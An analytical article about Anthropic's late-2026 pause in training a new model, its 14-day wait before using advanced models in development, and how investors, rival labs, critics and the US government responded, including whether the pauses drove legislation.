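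The announcement also shows how competition limits what a developer will do alone. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a more advanced model to help develop future ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the gap to pressure from investors and rivals. A sincere developer that would wait longer if its rivals had to might choose 14 days, but so might one that wanted credit for a small sacrifice. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can shorten or drop the wait.

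Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term. But he says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't see.

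### How others responded

Investors seemed to welcome the delay. Anthropic had begun trading on November 19, after raising $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. Its shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of Amodei's announcement. Scripps News puts the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so the rise added roughly $180 billion to $210 billion. The fictional Anthropic in the LessWrong story loses about that much by pausing.

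The two cases differ because the imaginary company stops indefinitely without explaining why. The rise may also have had little to do with the delay. The shares had fallen below their offering price of $83 the week before, during a sell-off in AI stocks, and may have been recovering. If investors did reward the delay, shareholders gained from it, and even a developer that saw no danger would have had a reason to announce one. Anthropic couldn't have been sure of that reaction in advance. The earlier pauses have no comparable measure because neither company's shares were publicly traded.

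Rivals responded more with statements than with pauses of their own. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's continued push. In September, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI joined Altman in supporting Amodei's call for a slowdown. After the November essay, OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Google kept releasing models, though a worried company might have done the same. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

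The American government rejected a general slowdown. The day after Amodei's September essay, President Trump told reporters that "Whoever wins AI wins", according to the Hindustan Times. Later that month, he agreed with China's President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". The voluntary White House accord at the end of September didn't oblige anyone to pause. In November, Amodei asked for mandatory testing, with powers to block models whose safeguards hadn't kept up with their abilities.

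Critics objected from both sides. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which had once been the company's closest ally. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, objected to the proposed laws. He argued that Amodei had explained how to keep AI under control but not how to control the officials who would have the power to shut it down. Neither criticism depends on whether Anthropic was sincere, so a costlier delay wouldn't have answered them.

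Government action followed the pauses, but the order of events can't establish that the pauses caused it. The incidents gave developers a reason to pause and gave officials a reason to act, whether or not anyone paused. Suppose developers pause after 90 of every 100 incidents and the government acts after 30, regardless of whether developers pause. About 27 of those 30 actions would still follow a pause.

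Some of the responses also began too early for the pauses to have caused them. According to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, US lawmakers were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill in early August, before OpenAI announced its two-week pause. The Hindustan Times reports that public anxiety had spread to evening news broadcasts and dinner-table conversations in the week before Amodei's first essay, after Anthropic researchers gave their own warnings. In late September, an incident, a halt, a summit with China and the White House accord all happened within ten days. The companies' employees and outside critics were pressing for a slowdown throughout.

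The November delay separates these influences better, because it didn't follow a new incident at Anthropic. But Amodei announced it in the same essay as his proposals for legislation, so if Congress acts on them, it will be hard to tell whether the delay or the proposals persuaded lawmakers.
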